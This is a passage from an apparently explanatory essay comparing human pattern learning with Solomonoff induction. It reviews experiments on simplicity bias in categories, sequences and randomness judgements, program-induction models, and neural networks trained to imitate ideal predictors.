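This problem is NP-hard, which means an efficient algorithm for all its cases would prove that P = NP. Kwisthout and colleagues cite proofs that two easier versions are also NP-hard. One is to find a combination whose probability is close to the highest, and the other is to find any combination whose probability is above a fixed level.

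However, NP-hardness is a worst-case property. Impagliazzo and Levin warn that the hard cases of such problems may be extremely rare, and that many of the problems have algorithms that are fast on average. So these proofs show that approximate inference can still be hard, but not that the inferences people make every day are. The argument from pseudorandom streams is stronger, because efficient predictors fail even when the seed is typical.

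Modellers often find that approximate algorithms are fast and accurate in practice. Kwisthout and colleagues argue that the algorithms do well because their inputs come from a restricted set of problems, which modellers should specify.

One restriction that works is bounded tree width, which roughly means that the network of dependencies looks like a chain or a tree, with few loops. Suppose the 30 conditions form a chain in which each depends directly only on the one before. We can then move along the chain, keeping only the best explanation that ends with the current condition true and the best that ends with it false. Each step compares four possibilities, so the calculation takes about 120 comparisons instead of a billion. The answer is exact, so the restriction makes the problem easy without any approximation.

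In *Approximating Bayes*, Levy (2025) raises a different difficulty, about what it means to say that the mind approximates one computation by carrying out another. He examines three interpretations and finds problems with each.

The best reply is that the brain, too, faces restricted problems. In *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity*, Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira (2026) write that the most general learning tasks are intractable if standard cryptographic conjectures hold, but that narrower tasks are more likely to have efficient solutions. A commenter on *Computation complexity of AGI design* similarly argued that trying every candidate is the best search strategy only if a failed attempt teaches you nothing about where to look next, which is rarely true in real environments. Unlike cryptographic streams, natural patterns such as the seasons and the paths of falling stones were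 not designed to be unpredictable.

This reply is probably right, but it makes the comparison with Solomonoff induction less informative. Solomonoff's method is distinctive because it considers every program. If people learn quickly because they ignore nearly all programs, a theory of human learning has to specify which ones they consider. "All the numbers are prime" and "all the shapes are convex" are good candidates, since they are short in ordinary language and quick to check on small examples. People could still prefer the shorter of two such rules, as they do on the Weighting reading, because a time limit restricts which rules they consider but doesn't determine how they choose among them.

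## Do people favour patterns with short descriptions?

The cognitive scientist Nick Chater and the computer scientist Paul Vitányi propose that simplicity is a unifying principle of cognitive science. This is close to the Weighting reading, on which people believe the shorter of two rules more strongly when both fit equally well. Culbertson and Kirby (2016) explain in *Simplicity and Specificity in Language* that a learner needs some way to choose among hypotheses that fit the same data, which a preference for simplicity would provide. Infinitely many curves pass through any set of points on a graph, and infinitely many hypotheses fit every past sunrise but predict that the sun will not rise tomorrow.

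### Short codes and probable hypotheses

Chater argued in 1996 that choosing the simplest hypothesis and choosing the most probable one can be the same thing. By Bayes' rule, the most probable hypothesis h, given data D, is the one with the highest value of P(h) × P(D|h), its prior probability times the probability it gives to the data. Taking logarithms and reversing the sign turns this into a search for the lowest value of

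−log2 P(h) − log2 P(D|h)

In information theory, the best code for a set of possibilities uses −log2 p bits for a possibility with probability p, so likely possibilities get short codes. The first term is therefore the number of bits needed to encode the hypothesis, and the second is the number needed to encode the data once the hypothesis is known.

The two coins from the first section illustrate this. Stating that the coin is fair (prior 0.99) takes about 0.01 bits, and recording five heads then takes 5 more. Stating that it is two-headed (prior 0.01) takes 6.64 bits, and recording the heads then takes none. The fair coin's total is 1.63 bits shorter, which makes it 2^1.63, or about 3.1, times as probable. Bayes' rule gives the same result, 76% and 24%. After seven heads the totals are 7.01 and 6.64 bits, so the two-headed coin is more probable.

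The argument works only if the code matches the prior. Every prior has a matching code, so anyone who follows Bayes' rule and picks the most probable hypothesis also picks the shortest code in some language. Researchers can therefore test the claim that people favour short descriptions only if they fix the language in advance, as with the choice of universal machine.

Products of human thought, such as languages, are poor evidence of how strongly people favour short descriptions. Languages are full of regularities that shorten their descriptions, such as the English plural "-s", which saves us from learning a separate word for several stars. But each generation learns its language from the last, and Culbertson and Kirby review simulations in which this repeated learning amplifies a weak bias until nearly every language shows its effect. A slight preference in each learner could therefore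 produce the same languages as a strong one, so we need experiments on individuals to tell which preference people have.

### Learning categories

In 1961, Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins published a study of how people learn categories based on three yes-or-no features. Three features give eight possible objects, and the categories that contain exactly four of them fall into six types. Type I depends on a single feature, such as being large. In type II, an object belongs if it has both of two features or neither. In type VI, it belongs if it has an even number of the three. Type I was the easiest to learn, followed by type II. Types III, IV and V were about equally hard, and type VI was the hardest.

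Feldman (2000), in *Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning*, proposed that this order reflects description length. His description language contains the features and the words "and", "or" and "not". The Boolean complexity of a category is the number of features in its shortest formula, counting repeats. Type II's formula is "both a and b, or neither a nor b", so its complexity is 4. Feldman's values for the six types, in order, were 1, 4, 6, 6, 6 and 10.

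He then tested 41 types of category, with three or four features and two to four objects in the smaller group. The 215 participants learned to recognise species of "amoeba" whose nuclei varied in shape, size, shading and number. For each species, a screen showed every possible amoeba, sorted into members and non-members, for 10 to 20 seconds. Participants then saw the amoebas one at a time and said which were members.

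Accuracy fell as Boolean complexity rose. Complexity and the choice of which group to label "examples" together explained about half the variation in performance. People did better when the smaller group had that label. Description length can't explain the labelling effect, because a category and its opposite have equally long formulas.

The match with the six original types is also less exact than it appears from Feldman's numbers. Finding the shortest formula is hard, so he used approximate methods, and shorter formulas exist for two of the types. His type III contains the objects with no features, only b, only c, or both a and c. The formula "neither a nor c, or c without b" picks out the same four objects with four mentions of features instead of six. Type IV, which contains the objects with at most one feature, needs only five mentions. The corrected values are 1, 4, 4, 5, 6 and 10,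 so type III should be as easy as type II, but people find it harder. The corrected values still rank the easiest and hardest types correctly.

A different choice of basic words would weaken Feldman's results much more. If the language also had a word for "one or the other but not both", type VI would need only three mentions, fewer than type III, although people find it the hardest of the six. The results therefore depend on "and", "or" and "not" having short descriptions in the language people use, and "an even number of" having a long one. This is a discovery about the human description language that we could not have deduced from the general idea that people prefer short descriptions.

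In *The logic of human learning*, a comment published with the study, Chater (2000) called this an important result in a restricted domain and asked how far it would generalise. The result challenged the prevailing view of concepts. According to the review *The Simplicity Principle in Human Concept Learning*, most theories of the time held that people store individual examples and do little summarising.

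The experiment is an incomplete test of the Weighting reading, though, because participants saw every possible amoeba with its correct label. Only one category fitted, so they had no rival rules to weigh. They found short rules easier to learn and remember, but they could have done so without thinking those rules more likely to be true.

### Predicting where a dot will go

*The language of geometry* (Amalric, Wang and colleagues, 2017) came closer to testing belief, because its participants had to predict what they had not yet seen. A dot appeared at one corner of an octagon, then another, and participants guessed where it would appear next. Adults began guessing after seeing the first two positions. After each mistake, the computer replayed the sequence with the correct answer, and they guessed the next position.

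The description language has instructions for moving one or two corners in either direction, reflecting the position across an axis, and jumping to the opposite corner. It can repeat any group of instructions, with or without a change each time. "Move two corners, four times" draws a square, and "do that twice, starting one corner further along the second time" draws two squares that together cover all eight corners of the octagon. Each instruction adds a fixed amount to the description's length, while repeating something n times adds an amount proportional to the logarithm of n. A sequence's complexity is the length of its shortest description.

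French adults guessed wrong 2.5% of the time when the dot simply went round the octagon, 23.5% for the two squares, and 59.5% for irregular sequences. Amalric and colleagues measured how closely the sequences' ranking by error rate matched their ranking by complexity, with 1 meaning a perfect match.

| Group | Participants | Correlation between complexity and errors |
|---|---|---|
| French adults | 23 | 0.75 |
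| French children aged about five | 47 | 0.51 |
| Munduruku teenagers and adults | 20 | 0.59 |

The Munduruku are an Amazonian people whose language has few words for geometry, and these participants had little access to schooling. Their results make it unlikely that the effect comes from geometry lessons.

For the adults, the correlation was still 0.73 when the researchers counted only guesses about the sixth to eighth positions, before anyone had seen the whole pattern. Many continuations were still possible at that stage, and people did best when the correct one belonged to a simple pattern. Their mistakes also suggest a preference for short descriptions. In one sequence, the dot visited four neighbouring corners in order and then jumped elsewhere. At the jump, 91% of adults guessed wrong, compared with 70% at the same point in irregular sequences. Most of them expected the dot to keep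 going round, which was the shortest rule that fitted what they had seen. But a habit of repeating the last move would produce the same mistake, so this error alone doesn't show that people were comparing description lengths.

Geometry seems to matter as well as repetition. A measure based only on how far the dot jumped correlated with the adults' errors at 0.60, and a version of the language without reflections correlated at 0.51. But complexity leaves a good deal unexplained. Four sequences had a complexity of 7, and the adults' error rates on them ranged from 15% to 27.5%.

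The researchers also had to adjust the language for different groups. Children and Munduruku participants had trouble with jumps to the opposite corner. In the model that best fitted the children, this instruction was available only 18% of the time, and repetitions inside repetitions only 14% of the time. The figures for the Munduruku were 26% and 54%. The researchers fitted these percentages to the same guesses that the model was meant to explain, although it's plausible that five-year-olds have fewer concepts than adults. They also caution that their language is narrow. It cannot describe even a simple shape such as an equilateral triangle.

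### Remembering two tones

The fairest way to test a description language is to take it from one task and apply it to another. Planton, van Kerkoerle and colleagues (2021) nearly did this in *A theory of memory for binary sequences*, where they cut the octagon language down to two positions and used it for sequences of a high and a low tone, called A and B. Only three operations remained: stay on the same tone, change to the other, and repeat.

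Take the sequence AABBAABBAABBAABB. Its shortest description is "play the same tone twice, and do that eight times, changing tone each time". The complexity values in the study follow from a cost of 2 for each instruction and 1 for each digit, which gives:

- "stay", the instruction that plays the current tone: 2
- the digit in "2 times", which makes the pair AA: 1
- the digit in "8 times", which makes eight pairs: 1
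- "change", which switches tone after each pair: 2

The total is 6. Listing all 16 tones with a separate instruction for each would bring it to 32. ABABABABABABABAB also has a complexity of 6, because it uses the same two instructions and the two digits of "16". Eight As followed by eight Bs have the same complexity. Length adds so little complexity in this language that the six tones ABAAAB, with a complexity of 10, count as more complex than six As followed by six Bs.

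In each experiment, participants heard a sequence eight times and then pressed a key whenever one of its tones was wrong. The researchers combined misses and response times into a single score in milliseconds, with higher scores meaning worse performance. Someone who had learned only that A usually follows B could notice when it didn't, without knowing the overall pattern. The last column of the table shows how much each extra unit of complexity added to the score after the researchers adjusted for this simpler kind of learning.

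| Tones in sequence | Participants | Sequences analysed | Added to score per unit of complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 28 | 10 | 52.2 ms |
| 12 | 20 | 12 | 24.2 ms |
| 8 | 32 | 35 | 10.8 ms |
| 6 | 23 | 31 | 1.4 ms (not distinguishable from zero) |

In a fifth experiment, 18 people did the task with eight tones and again with eight coloured patches. Complexity correlated with their scores at 0.63 for the tones and 0.76 for the patches, so the effect isn't confined to hearing.

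For the 16-tone sequences, the correlation between complexity and performance was 0.98, which is very high for psychology. It comes from average scores on only ten sequences, which the researchers chose to cover a wide range of complexity. Averaging also hides the differences between people. When Planton and colleagues calculated the correlation separately for each participant in the four experiments in the table, the mean was 0.31. Selection is less of a concern in the experiments with six and eight tones, which used every possible six-tone sequence and every eight-tone sequence with equal numbers of As and Bs.

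The effect disappears for six tones, probably because people can hold six items in memory without compressing them. This suggests that short descriptions help mainly by saving memory. If people expected simple patterns because they thought them more probable, simplicity might have helped at least slightly at six tones too, although the task may not have been sensitive enough to show it.

People's mistakes in recalling sequences are better evidence that they expect simple patterns. *The Information-theoretic and Algorithmic Approach to Human, Animal and Artificial Cognition* (Gauvrit, Zenil and Tegnér, 2015) describes a study that used the electronic game Simon, in which players repeat a growing series of colours. The complexity of a series predicted correct recall better than its length did. When players got a series wrong, the one they produced was on average simpler than the original. A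 Bayesian learner with a simplicity bias would make this kind of mistake, because it would fill gaps in its memory with whatever pattern seemed most probable, but so would a memory that saves space by dropping details.

### Judging what is random

A fair coin is as likely to produce HHHHHTTTTT as HTTHTHHHTT, since each has a probability of 1 in 1,024. But people tend to say that the second is more likely. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky explained this as a faulty shortcut, in which people judge a sequence by how much it resembles a typical random one.

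Gauvrit and colleagues favour another explanation, on which people answer a different question from the one they were asked. We rarely need to know how likely a coin is to produce a particular sequence, but we often need to know whether something we have seen happened by chance. With equal priors for a coin and some unknown rule, Bayes' rule gives

probability of a coin, given s = P(s|coin) / (P(s|coin) + P(s|rule))

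where s is the sequence. P(s|coin) is the same for all sequences of ten tosses, so the answer depends on P(s|rule), the chance that an unspecified rule would produce s. Gauvrit and colleagues use algorithmic probability for this, a close relative of the Solomonoff prior that counts only programs that print s and then stop.

They estimate it with what they call the coding theorem method, which doesn't rely on a single machine. They ran a huge sample of small Turing machines, which are simple idealised computers, on blank tapes and counted how often each sequence came out. They report that the results stayed fairly stable when they varied the sample or replaced the Turing machines with another kind of simple program. This is less arbitrary than hand-picking a machine, though using small machines and counting them all equally is still a choice.

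With this method, the probability that the source is random is 0.83 for HTTHTHHHTT and 0.58 for HHHHHTTTTT. The order agrees with intuition, but the second number is odd. The probability started at 0.5, so five heads followed by five tails made a random source slightly more likely, whereas many people would presumably start to doubt it. The method seems better at ranking sequences than at reproducing the strength of people's beliefs.

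In a 2013 experiment by Matthews, people judged whether longer sequences, of 21 symbols, came from a random process or a deterministic one. Gauvrit and colleagues report that algorithmic complexity, calculated with the same tools, was a good predictor of which sequences people judged to be random. They say it also accounts for biases in the sequences people produce when asked to be random.

These judgments are the closest evidence to the Weighting reading, because people are stating a belief about where a pattern came from, not just remembering it. But experience could produce the same judgments. Gauvrit and colleagues discuss a 2010 proposal by Hsu and others that people learn what looks random from the world around them. To test it, Hsu and others counted how often small black-and-white grids occurred in photographs of nature and compared this with how random people thought the grids looked.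 Simple patterns such as solid blocks and straight edges are presumably common in nature, so familiarity and description length would often favour the same patterns.

### A universal language or a small one?

Planton and colleagues compared algorithmic probability, which comes from universal computation, with the language for tones, which has only three operations. They used 77 of their sequences with 6 to 12 tones, and scored each measure of complexity by how well it fitted people's performance, with a penalty for extra parameters. Lower scores are better, and the best measure's score is set to 0.

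| Measure, after allowing for unexpected tone changes | Score |
|---|---|
| Three-operation language, without splitting runs of one tone | 0 |
| Three-operation language | 9 |
| Number of symmetrical stretches | 52 |
| Change complexity (amount of change within stretches of every length) | 57 |
| Algorithmic complexity, from the coding theorem method | 60 |

The measure most like Solomonoff's came last of these five. Its main fault is that it rises steeply with length, from about 15 for six tones to between 31 and 35 for twelve. People did no better with the irregular six-tone sequence ABAAAB (average score 778 ms) than with six As followed by six Bs (766 ms).

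This doesn't rule out a universal mental language. The coding theorem method averages over one particular collection of machines, and we could design a universal machine on which "stay", "change" and "repeat" have short codes. On simple sequences, it would rank patterns much as the three-operation language does. To find out whether people's mental language is universal, researchers would need to test patterns that a small language cannot compress, such as a high tone at every prime position. These experiments show which operations have short codes for people, but not the limits of what their language can express. Research on judgments of randomness has the same limitation. Planton and colleagues note that models much less powerful than a Turing machine, able to recognise repetitions, alternations and symmetries, already fit those judgments well.

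Across all the auditory experiments, including the one with 16 tones, another measure, change complexity, predicted average performance almost as well as the small language did, with a correlation of 0.81 against 0.82. Change complexity did clearly worse in the more careful comparison, which allows for differences between participants. Still, on most measures ABABABAB is simple and a jumbled sequence is complex. Planton and colleagues suggest that future studies look for sequences on which the measures differ.

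The best measure in the table was devised to fix a poor prediction. In the language, ABBAAB has a simple description, "stay, then change" done three times, with a complexity of 5. This description cuts the sequence into AB, BA and AB, which splits both the double B and the double A. In the 12-tone experiment, people found ABBAABABBAAB, the same sequence played twice, much harder than predicted. The researchers suspected that people first group identical neighbours and then look for repetition among the groups. If descriptions may not split these groups, the complexity of ABBAAB rises to 9. The new rule improved the fit, but it was partly a response to the same data, so it needs testing on new sequences.

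If the repair is right, people's performance depends on the shortest description they are likely to find, which may be longer than the shortest one that exists. Solomonoff's weights don't depend on how hard a program is to find. They also halve with each extra bit in a program, but the experiments show only that longer descriptions go with worse performance or less belief that a rule is at work. A much weaker preference for short descriptions could produce the same ranking.

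The preference for short descriptions may not be unique to people. Gauvrit and colleagues cite experiments in which scout ants found food in a maze and passed on the route, a series of left and right turns, to their foraging team. The ants took less time to communicate simple routes than complex ones. If ants also benefit from short descriptions, a simplicity bias alone cannot explain why people can learn so many more kinds of pattern than other animals.

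## Do people find patterns by searching among program-like rules?

In the LessWrong debate, Kosoy contrasted patterns such as "all the numbers are prime" with those that most pattern recognition software finds. Such software, she wrote, treats examples as points in space and divides the space with surfaces of a few simple kinds, which might be how unconscious vision works but not conscious thought. Her critic replied with a list of statistical methods that supposedly learn the same patterns and resemble the brain more closely:

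- A Gaussian mixture model describes data as a blend of bell-shaped clusters. A Dirichlet process version also estimates how many clusters there are.
- Latent Dirichlet allocation, a topic model, treats each document as a mixture of topics, and each topic as a set of probabilities for words.
- Latent semantic analysis compresses a table of word counts into a few dimensions, so that words from similar documents end up close together.
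- A Boltzmann machine is a network of on-off units. Training adjusts its connections until its random activity produces each pattern about as often as the data do.

Bell-shaped clusters represent primes poorly, because a cluster that covers 5, 7, 11 and 13 also covers 6, 8 and 12. A Boltzmann machine with enough units can represent any set of ten-digit binary numbers, including the primes below 1,024. But it would probably need most of those primes as training examples, and it can't classify 1,031 because it has no unit for an eleventh digit.

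So the critic was right that a statistical method can represent such a pattern. It is harder to say whether the method can learn the pattern from a few examples and extend it to unfamiliar cases, as a person can after thinking of "they are all prime".

### Learning rules for lists

Psychologists have tested program induction, the idea that people learn by inferring a program-like rule that would generate what they observe. In *Symbolic metaprogram search improves learning efficiency and explains rule learning in humans* (2024), Rule, Piantadosi and colleagues asked people to learn rules that turn one list of numbers into another. One rule turns [1, 3, 9, 7] into [1, 1, 3, 3, 9, 9, 7, 7], and nearly everyone learned it within three examples. About half the participants never worked out a harder rule, which outputs the third, second and first numbers, then a 4, then the fifth and seventh numbers.

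The researchers wrote 250 rules. Each participant worked on ten of them, with 11 trials per rule. On each trial they saw a list, typed what they thought the rule would turn it into, and then saw the correct answer. Earlier examples stayed on the screen. The researchers excluded 106 of the 498 participants, mostly for signs that they weren't trying. They compared people with computer models on 100 of the rules.

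On average, people typed exactly the right list 52% of the time, and accuracy on individual rules ranged from 4% to 87%. A random guess would succeed about once in 10^30 attempts. For 99 of the 100 rules, at least one person had learned the rule within eight trials. Programming experience made little difference, with average accuracy of 49% for people with none and 53% for people with a lot.

These results support a weaker version of the Range reading, which is that people can learn a very wide range of patterns. They don't show what share of all patterns people can learn, because the researchers tried to write learnable rules.

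Six models attempted the same 100 rules. Codex, an early language model for code, wrote its answers in Python. The others built programs from a small set of operations, such as taking the first number of a list, comparing two numbers, or applying a rule again to the rest of the list.

| Model | How it looks for a program | Budget per trial | Rules learned, compared with people |
|---|---|---|---|
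| Enumerate | Tries programs roughly in order of length, shortest first | Over 1 million steps | No better than the 25th percentile |
| Metagol | Builds logical proofs from templates | Over 1 billion steps | No better than the 25th percentile |
| RobustFill | Samples programs suggested by a neural network | About 10,000 steps | No better than the 25th percentile |
| Codex | Writes one Python program | One answer | About the 25th percentile |
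| Fleet | Makes random changes to its current program and usually keeps improvements | 500,000 steps | Close to the median |
| MPL | Works like Fleet, but can also use operations that rewrite whole programs | 500,000 steps | Close to the median |

Enumerate is the closest of these to Levin search, and it did badly because the number of candidates grows fast with program length. If people search for rules, they almost certainly don't start with the shortest programs and move on to longer ones.

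MPL is the model that Rule and colleagues designed. Its extra operations let it start from the data. For the rule that repeats every number, it goes through three stages:

1. It memorises the examples.
2. It breaks them into steps. A list that starts with 1 becomes 1, 1, followed by whatever the rule makes of the rest. A list that starts with 3 becomes 3, 3, followed by whatever the rule makes of the rest.
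3. It lines up these steps and replaces the parts that differ with a variable. A list that starts with x becomes x, x, followed by whatever the rule makes of the rest.

MPL needed only three operations to reach this general program. A blind search would have to build it piece by piece.

MPL's prior gives equal weight to the length of the final program and the length of the recipe that produced it. If the program takes 30 bits and the recipe takes 10, the prior is proportional to 2^-20. When the researchers removed either length from the prior, the model learned far fewer rules. This fits the earlier suggestion, from experiments on memory for tones, that what matters for people is the shortest description they are likely to find.

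Half a million steps is far too many for a person. The median response took 14.7 seconds, and a quarter of responses took longer than 29.5 seconds. In 29.5 seconds, a person could consider 3,000 to 6,000 candidates at 5 to 10 milliseconds each, or 30 to 60 at half a second to a second each. With only 5,000 steps per trial, MPL still learned at least 84% as fast as before, while Fleet got much worse. Even with 50 steps, MPL stayed within the range of human performance.

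But most of the 100 rules call for the kinds of reasoning that the researchers had built into MPL. It did badly where it lacked a suitable operation, and it never gave a correct answer on 12 rules, all of which involve applying a step repeatedly. These include adding up a list, reversing it and finding its largest number, and people got those three right well over half the time. So the study shows how much a good set of operations speeds up a search, but not that people use the particular ones in MPL. Rule and colleagues expect people to have a larger and more sophisticated set.

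### Five guesses instead of 500,000

Piriyakulkij, Acquaviva and colleagues (2026), in *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code*, got their candidate rules from a language model, GPT-4. Each hypothesis in their model has an English description and a Python program that carries it out. The model keeps a small set of hypotheses, known as particles, and updates the set after each example:

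1. GPT-4 receives the examples and the current hypotheses, and proposes new ones.
2. The model weights each hypothesis by its prior, which favours short English descriptions, and by how well its program reproduces the examples. It allows for a small chance that an example is wrong. If that chance is 1%, each failure to reproduce an example makes a hypothesis 99 times less credible than one that succeeds.
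3. The model drops hypotheses with little weight and makes extra copies of those with a lot.

With five proposals per example, this model predicted which rules people would find hard much better than Rule and colleagues' model did with 500,000 steps. It also most closely matched how people's accuracy changed from trial to trial on 70 of the 100 easier rules. Rule and colleagues' model was closest on about half of the other 30, and a version that processed all the examples at once was closest on the rest.

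The comparison between five and 500,000 overstates the new model's advantage, because GPT-4 had already learned from an enormous amount of text and code. Picking one candidate out of 500,000 takes about 19 bits of information, compared with about 2 bits for one out of five. Training in effect supplied the other 17 bits by making the right kind of rule likely to come up early. Adults also bring years of experience to the task, so this may be a fair model of them, but it doesn't explain how people come to have such good first guesses. GPT-4 might also have seen the rules, which were public. Rule and colleagues had the same worry about Codex, and found that Codex did about as well on newly generated examples.

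The prior also favors short descriptions much less strongly than Solomonoff's does. For the list rules, a description's weight is proportional to 1 divided by its length, so a 20-word description gets half the weight of a 10-word one. If the weight halved with every extra word, the longer description would get 1/1,024 of the shorter one's weight. The researchers used a steeper prior for a task about categories of numbers, under which the same 10 extra words reduce the weight by a factor of about 22,000. Since they chose a different prior for each task, we can't infer from the good fit how strongly people prefer short descriptions.

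They also tested the model on Zendo, a game in which players build arrangements of coloured shapes to discover a hidden rule. After seven experiments, players judged whether eight new arrangements followed the rule. Giving the model more computation eventually made its judgements less like people's. This suggests that people consider few hypotheses. It also counts against the Prediction reading, on which people's forecasts are close to ideal, because the model should then match people better as it approaches the ideal. The evidence is indirect, though, because the ideal here is Bayesian reasoning about rules that GPT-4 can propose, which is much narrower than Solomonoff induction.

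Piriyakulkij and colleagues report that language models without the Bayesian inference neither solve the list tasks nor match people on them. This is weak evidence about newer language models, because the researchers deliberately left out models trained to reason at length. They thought GPT-4's training was closer to how people learn associations. They also acknowledge that their hypotheses have to be definable in clear English, which is hard even for a concept like "chair", and that their model is unlikely to explain fast judgements that people can't put into words.

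### Melodies and a library of parts

Zhou, Nagy and colleagues (2026), in *Path-dependent program induction under resource constraints explains human sequence learning*, propose that people build up a library of reusable parts, which could explain where good first guesses come from. Their model describes melodies with operations such as "go up", "repeat" and "reverse". It keeps one library for the current melody and another for parts that have proved useful across melodies. A part in a library takes less memory to store, because a short pointer can stand in for it, and it is also more likely to come up as a candidate.

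The model has a limited memory and a limited capacity for search. For memory, it tries to minimise

number of wrong notes + β × length of the program

where a large β means that storing a long program is costly. Suppose an exact program has length 6, and a simpler one has length 3 but gets one note wrong. If β is 0.1, the exact program costs 0.6 and the simpler one costs 1.3, so the exact one wins. If β is 1, the costs are 6 and 4, and the model accepts the wrong note. The formula resembles the Bayesian score from the last section, but here a long program is expensive to remember, which is different from being unlikely to be true.

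The search budget limits how many candidates the model evaluates at each step, and a backtracking budget limits how many earlier decisions it can revise. Suppose the model is given the notes D, E, F and adopts the rule "keep going up". The next note is B instead of the predicted G, and then the B repeats. With enough backtracking, the model can replace its first rule with "go up from D for three notes, then play B four times".

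In simulations, considering more candidates helped only modestly. It helped even less once the model had built a useful library, because even a brief search then found good candidates.

The researchers then tested 96 people on five real melodies, each divided into six segments of about 15 notes. Participants copied a segment note by note with visual cues, then tried to play it from memory. After five segments they had to predict the sixth. In the memory test they got 46% of notes wrong, compared with 83% for random guessing and 64% for a Markov model, which predicts each note from the one before.

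Their mistakes tended to simplify the melody, and simplifications were more than five times as common as mistakes that repeated earlier notes. This result depends partly on the researchers' choice of operations, since they counted a mistake as a simplification when the mistaken version had a shorter program in their language. The pauses in people's playing are more independent evidence. People played runs of about five notes separated by longer pauses, which tended to come where the model moved from one part of its program to the next.

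Zhou and colleagues fitted five models to each person's choices. The model with two libraries fitted best for 53 of the 96 people, a version with one library for 21, and a version with the same operations but no library for 17. Models that could only repeat notes or memorise chunks fitted best for the remaining five. The two-library model also best predicted how people would continue a melody. It was much worse at predicting who would do well. Its estimates of people's error rates correlated with the real ones at only 0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the differences between people.

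A model that combines operations into programs therefore described nearly everyone best. But the researchers compared it only with other program models and very simple statistical ones. None of the five was a neural network, and the Markov model predicts each note from only the one before it. The critic on LessWrong was thinking of much more powerful statistical methods.

### Do these results show programs in the head?

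A model can predict what people do without describing how they do it. Griffiths et al. (2024) argue that Bayesian models and neural networks are complementary because they belong to different levels of analysis. A Bayesian model can describe the problem a learner solves and what a good solution looks like, while a neural network describes a mechanism that might produce such a solution. On this view, the brain could be a neural network whose behaviour we can usefully describe as inference about programs.

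The Search reading makes the stronger claim that people actually produce rules, test them and drop the ones that fail. We can't tell whether this is true from average learning curves. Suppose ten people each jump from always wrong to always right, each on a different one of ten trials. The average rises smoothly by 10 percentage points a trial, although nobody improved gradually. About 16 people tried each of the list rules, and the curves that Piriyakulkij and colleagues matched were averages of this kind. To look for sudden jumps, we need to follow individuals. Rule and colleagues also asked people to write down each rule in words at the end of a round. Asking after every trial would show more directly whether people drop one rule for another, although explaining themselves might change how they think.

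Another approach is to test whether a network can make the same predictions without searching. In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) trained networks to imitate Solomonoff induction. They relied on the fact that a universal machine fed random bits produces sequences in the proportions given by the Solomonoff prior. In the worked example from the first section, 65 of every 66 outputs that begin with 010101 continue with a 0. A network that learned to predict these outputs as well as possible would give 0 a probability of 65/66, without running any programs when it made the prediction.

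In practice, the researchers stopped each random program after 1,000 steps and trained the networks on outputs of up to 256 symbols. Larger networks predicted better. Some of what the networks learned also transferred to other tasks, but their accuracy rose only slightly on a set of 15 algorithmic tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings.

In a separate test, the researchers trained networks on sources in which the next symbol depends on a varying number of earlier ones. A large Transformer (the type of network behind most language models) matched the optimal predictor for these sources. But Transformers did poorly on sequences of 1,024 symbols, four times as long as those in training. Grau-Moya and colleagues acknowledge they can't guarantee that their networks share the universality of Solomonoff induction.

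Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, show that a network can come close to ideal prediction on average and still predict some sequences badly. Suppose a network's total loss, averaged over all sequences weighted by the Solomonoff prior, is within 0.01 bits of the ideal. It could match the ideal predictor everywhere except after one opening with a probability of one in 2^20, or about one in a million, where it gives 50/50 odds for each bit. Each of those predictions adds at most one bit of loss when the opening occurs, and so at most about a millionth of a bit to the average. The network can make 10,485 of them without exceeding 0.01 bits. By contrast, the ideal predictor's total error has a small upper bound on any sequence that a short program prints.

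If an imitation is η bits worse than the ideal on average, with sources weighted by their prior, its extra error on a single source of complexity K can be as large as about η × 2^K. If the learner moves to a new environment where some sources are up to C times as common as they were in training, the theorem's limit on the extra error from imperfect learning grows by a factor of C.

A brain that evolution and experience tuned to common patterns could have the same weakness. It might predict everyday events almost as well as an ideal reasoner and still fail completely on a rare pattern that a short program generates. Good average performance, which most experiments on people measure, therefore doesn't establish the Range reading.

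### Giving a network a preference for simple rules

Neural networks usually need many more examples than people do, which is a problem for the view that the brain finds rules without anything like a program search. McCoy and Griffiths (2023), in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, tried to close this gap. They began with Yang and Piantadosi's Bayesian model, which learns formal languages. A formal language is a set of strings defined by a rule, such as AB, ABAB, ABABAB and so on. The model's prior favours languages with short definitions.

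McCoy and Griffiths drew thousands of languages from a prior of this kind. They trained a copy of their network briefly on each one, then adjusted the original network's starting connections so that the next copy would learn faster. They tested the resulting network on 56 languages it had not seen. It needed about as few examples as the Bayesian model, while an ordinary network with the same architecture needed about ten times as many. The Bayesian model took between a minute and seven days to learn a language, and their trained network took at most two and a half minutes. McCoy and Griffiths don't claim that people acquire their biases in this way.

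If these results hold, a network can learn rules from a few examples without searching for a program, so quick learning by people wouldn't show that they search. But *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks"* (Well, Tarshish and colleagues, 2026) argues that the scoring hid a difference. The scoring considered only the 25 most frequent strings in each language, and the network had often seen many of those in training.

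They tested the network on strings made of some number of As followed by the same number of Bs, which requires counting. After training on 1,000 strings, none with more than 16 As, the network got a perfect score on the 25 most frequent strings. But it predicted the end of the string correctly only up to 38 As, and beyond that it predicted the end too early. Training on 100,000 strings raised the limit only to 45. Yang and Piantadosi's model had found the actual rule, which works for any number. Networks of this type can count in principle, so this one probably failed to learn how.

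Longer training also made the network overfit, so it kept improving on the strings it had seen while getting worse on others. Well and colleagues conclude that McCoy and Griffiths gave the network a good starting point but no real prior. Goodale, Mascarenhas and Lakretz (2025), in *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors*, likewise found that networks trained this way do not learn a prior based on simplicity.

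So a network can learn from few examples, as the critic on LessWrong might have hoped, but so far it does much worse on unfamiliar cases. The experiments on people haven't tested this properly. The lists in Rule and colleagues' study never had more than 15 numbers, in either the examples or the questions. A better experiment would teach people a rule on short lists and then ask them to apply it to a list of 100 numbers. Someone who has found the rule "repeat every number" should make only occasional slips, however long the list is. If people instead made consistent errors beyond some length, as the network did, that would be good evidence that they had never found the rule.

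## Where does human inference depart from Solomonoff induction?

The experiments described so far mostly measured how well people find patterns. People's mistakes are more useful for comparing them with Solomonoff induction, because an ideal predictor would never make some of those mistakes, however little data it had.

### The order of the examples

In the number game, which the psychologist Joshua Tenenbaum devised, a player sees examples from a hidden category of numbers between 1 and 100, such as "square numbers", and guesses which other numbers belong to it. Thaker, Tenenbaum and Gershman published a version in 2017 that varied the order of the examples. Piriyakulkij and colleagues, who modelled the results, give the two orders:

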